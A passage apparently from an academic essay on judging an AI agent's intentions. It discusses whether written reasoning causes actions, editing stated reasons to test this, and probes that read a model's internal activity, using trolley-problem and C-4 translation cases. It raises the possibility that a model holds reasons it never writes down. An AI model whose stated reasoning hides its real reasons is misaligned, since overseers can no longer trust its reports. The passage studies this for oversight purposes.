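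The written reasoning may also affect what the model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies an agent that moves through a simple grid described in text, where the researchers know the best action at every step. They report that changing the reasoning text can strongly redirect the agent. In that setting, at least, the text seems to influence the agent's decision rather than only describe it afterward.

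An inspector could build on this by removing a stated reason and checking whether the model still performs the act. If deleting "this will save P1 and P2" made no difference, the rescue might not have been the real reason. But the edit could also give the model a new aim instead of exposing the old one, as the extra sentence about C-4 may have done. Even if every written reason affected the act, the model might have had others that it never wrote down.

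A probe is usually a small program that researchers train to read a particular kind of information from a model's internal activity, so it doesn't rely on the model's own account. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* cites earlier work in which probes recovered spatial and other task-related information. The 2026 study of goal-directedness cites work on a model that was trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board, which influenced its predictions.

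Probes of this kind could help establish what an agent foresees. They might show that a system represents P3 on the side track and expects the trolley to hit him. That would supply part of the causal model that the definitions of intention require. If the system also represented the collision as what stops the trolley, that would be relevant to F4, but the representation might be wrong about the railway or play no part in the decision.

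Knowing what a system foresees is not enough to tell whether it meets F3a or F3b, because a bystander who wants to save P1 and P2 expects the same collision as one who wants P3 dead. A probe for intention would need training examples in which researchers already knew whether the system intended the harm or only foresaw it. They could label the examples using behavioural tests, but the probe would then learn the tests' mistakes too. For instance, labelling the C-4 translation by the behavioural definition would train the probe to find an intention to teach bomb-making in a model that may only have been translating French.
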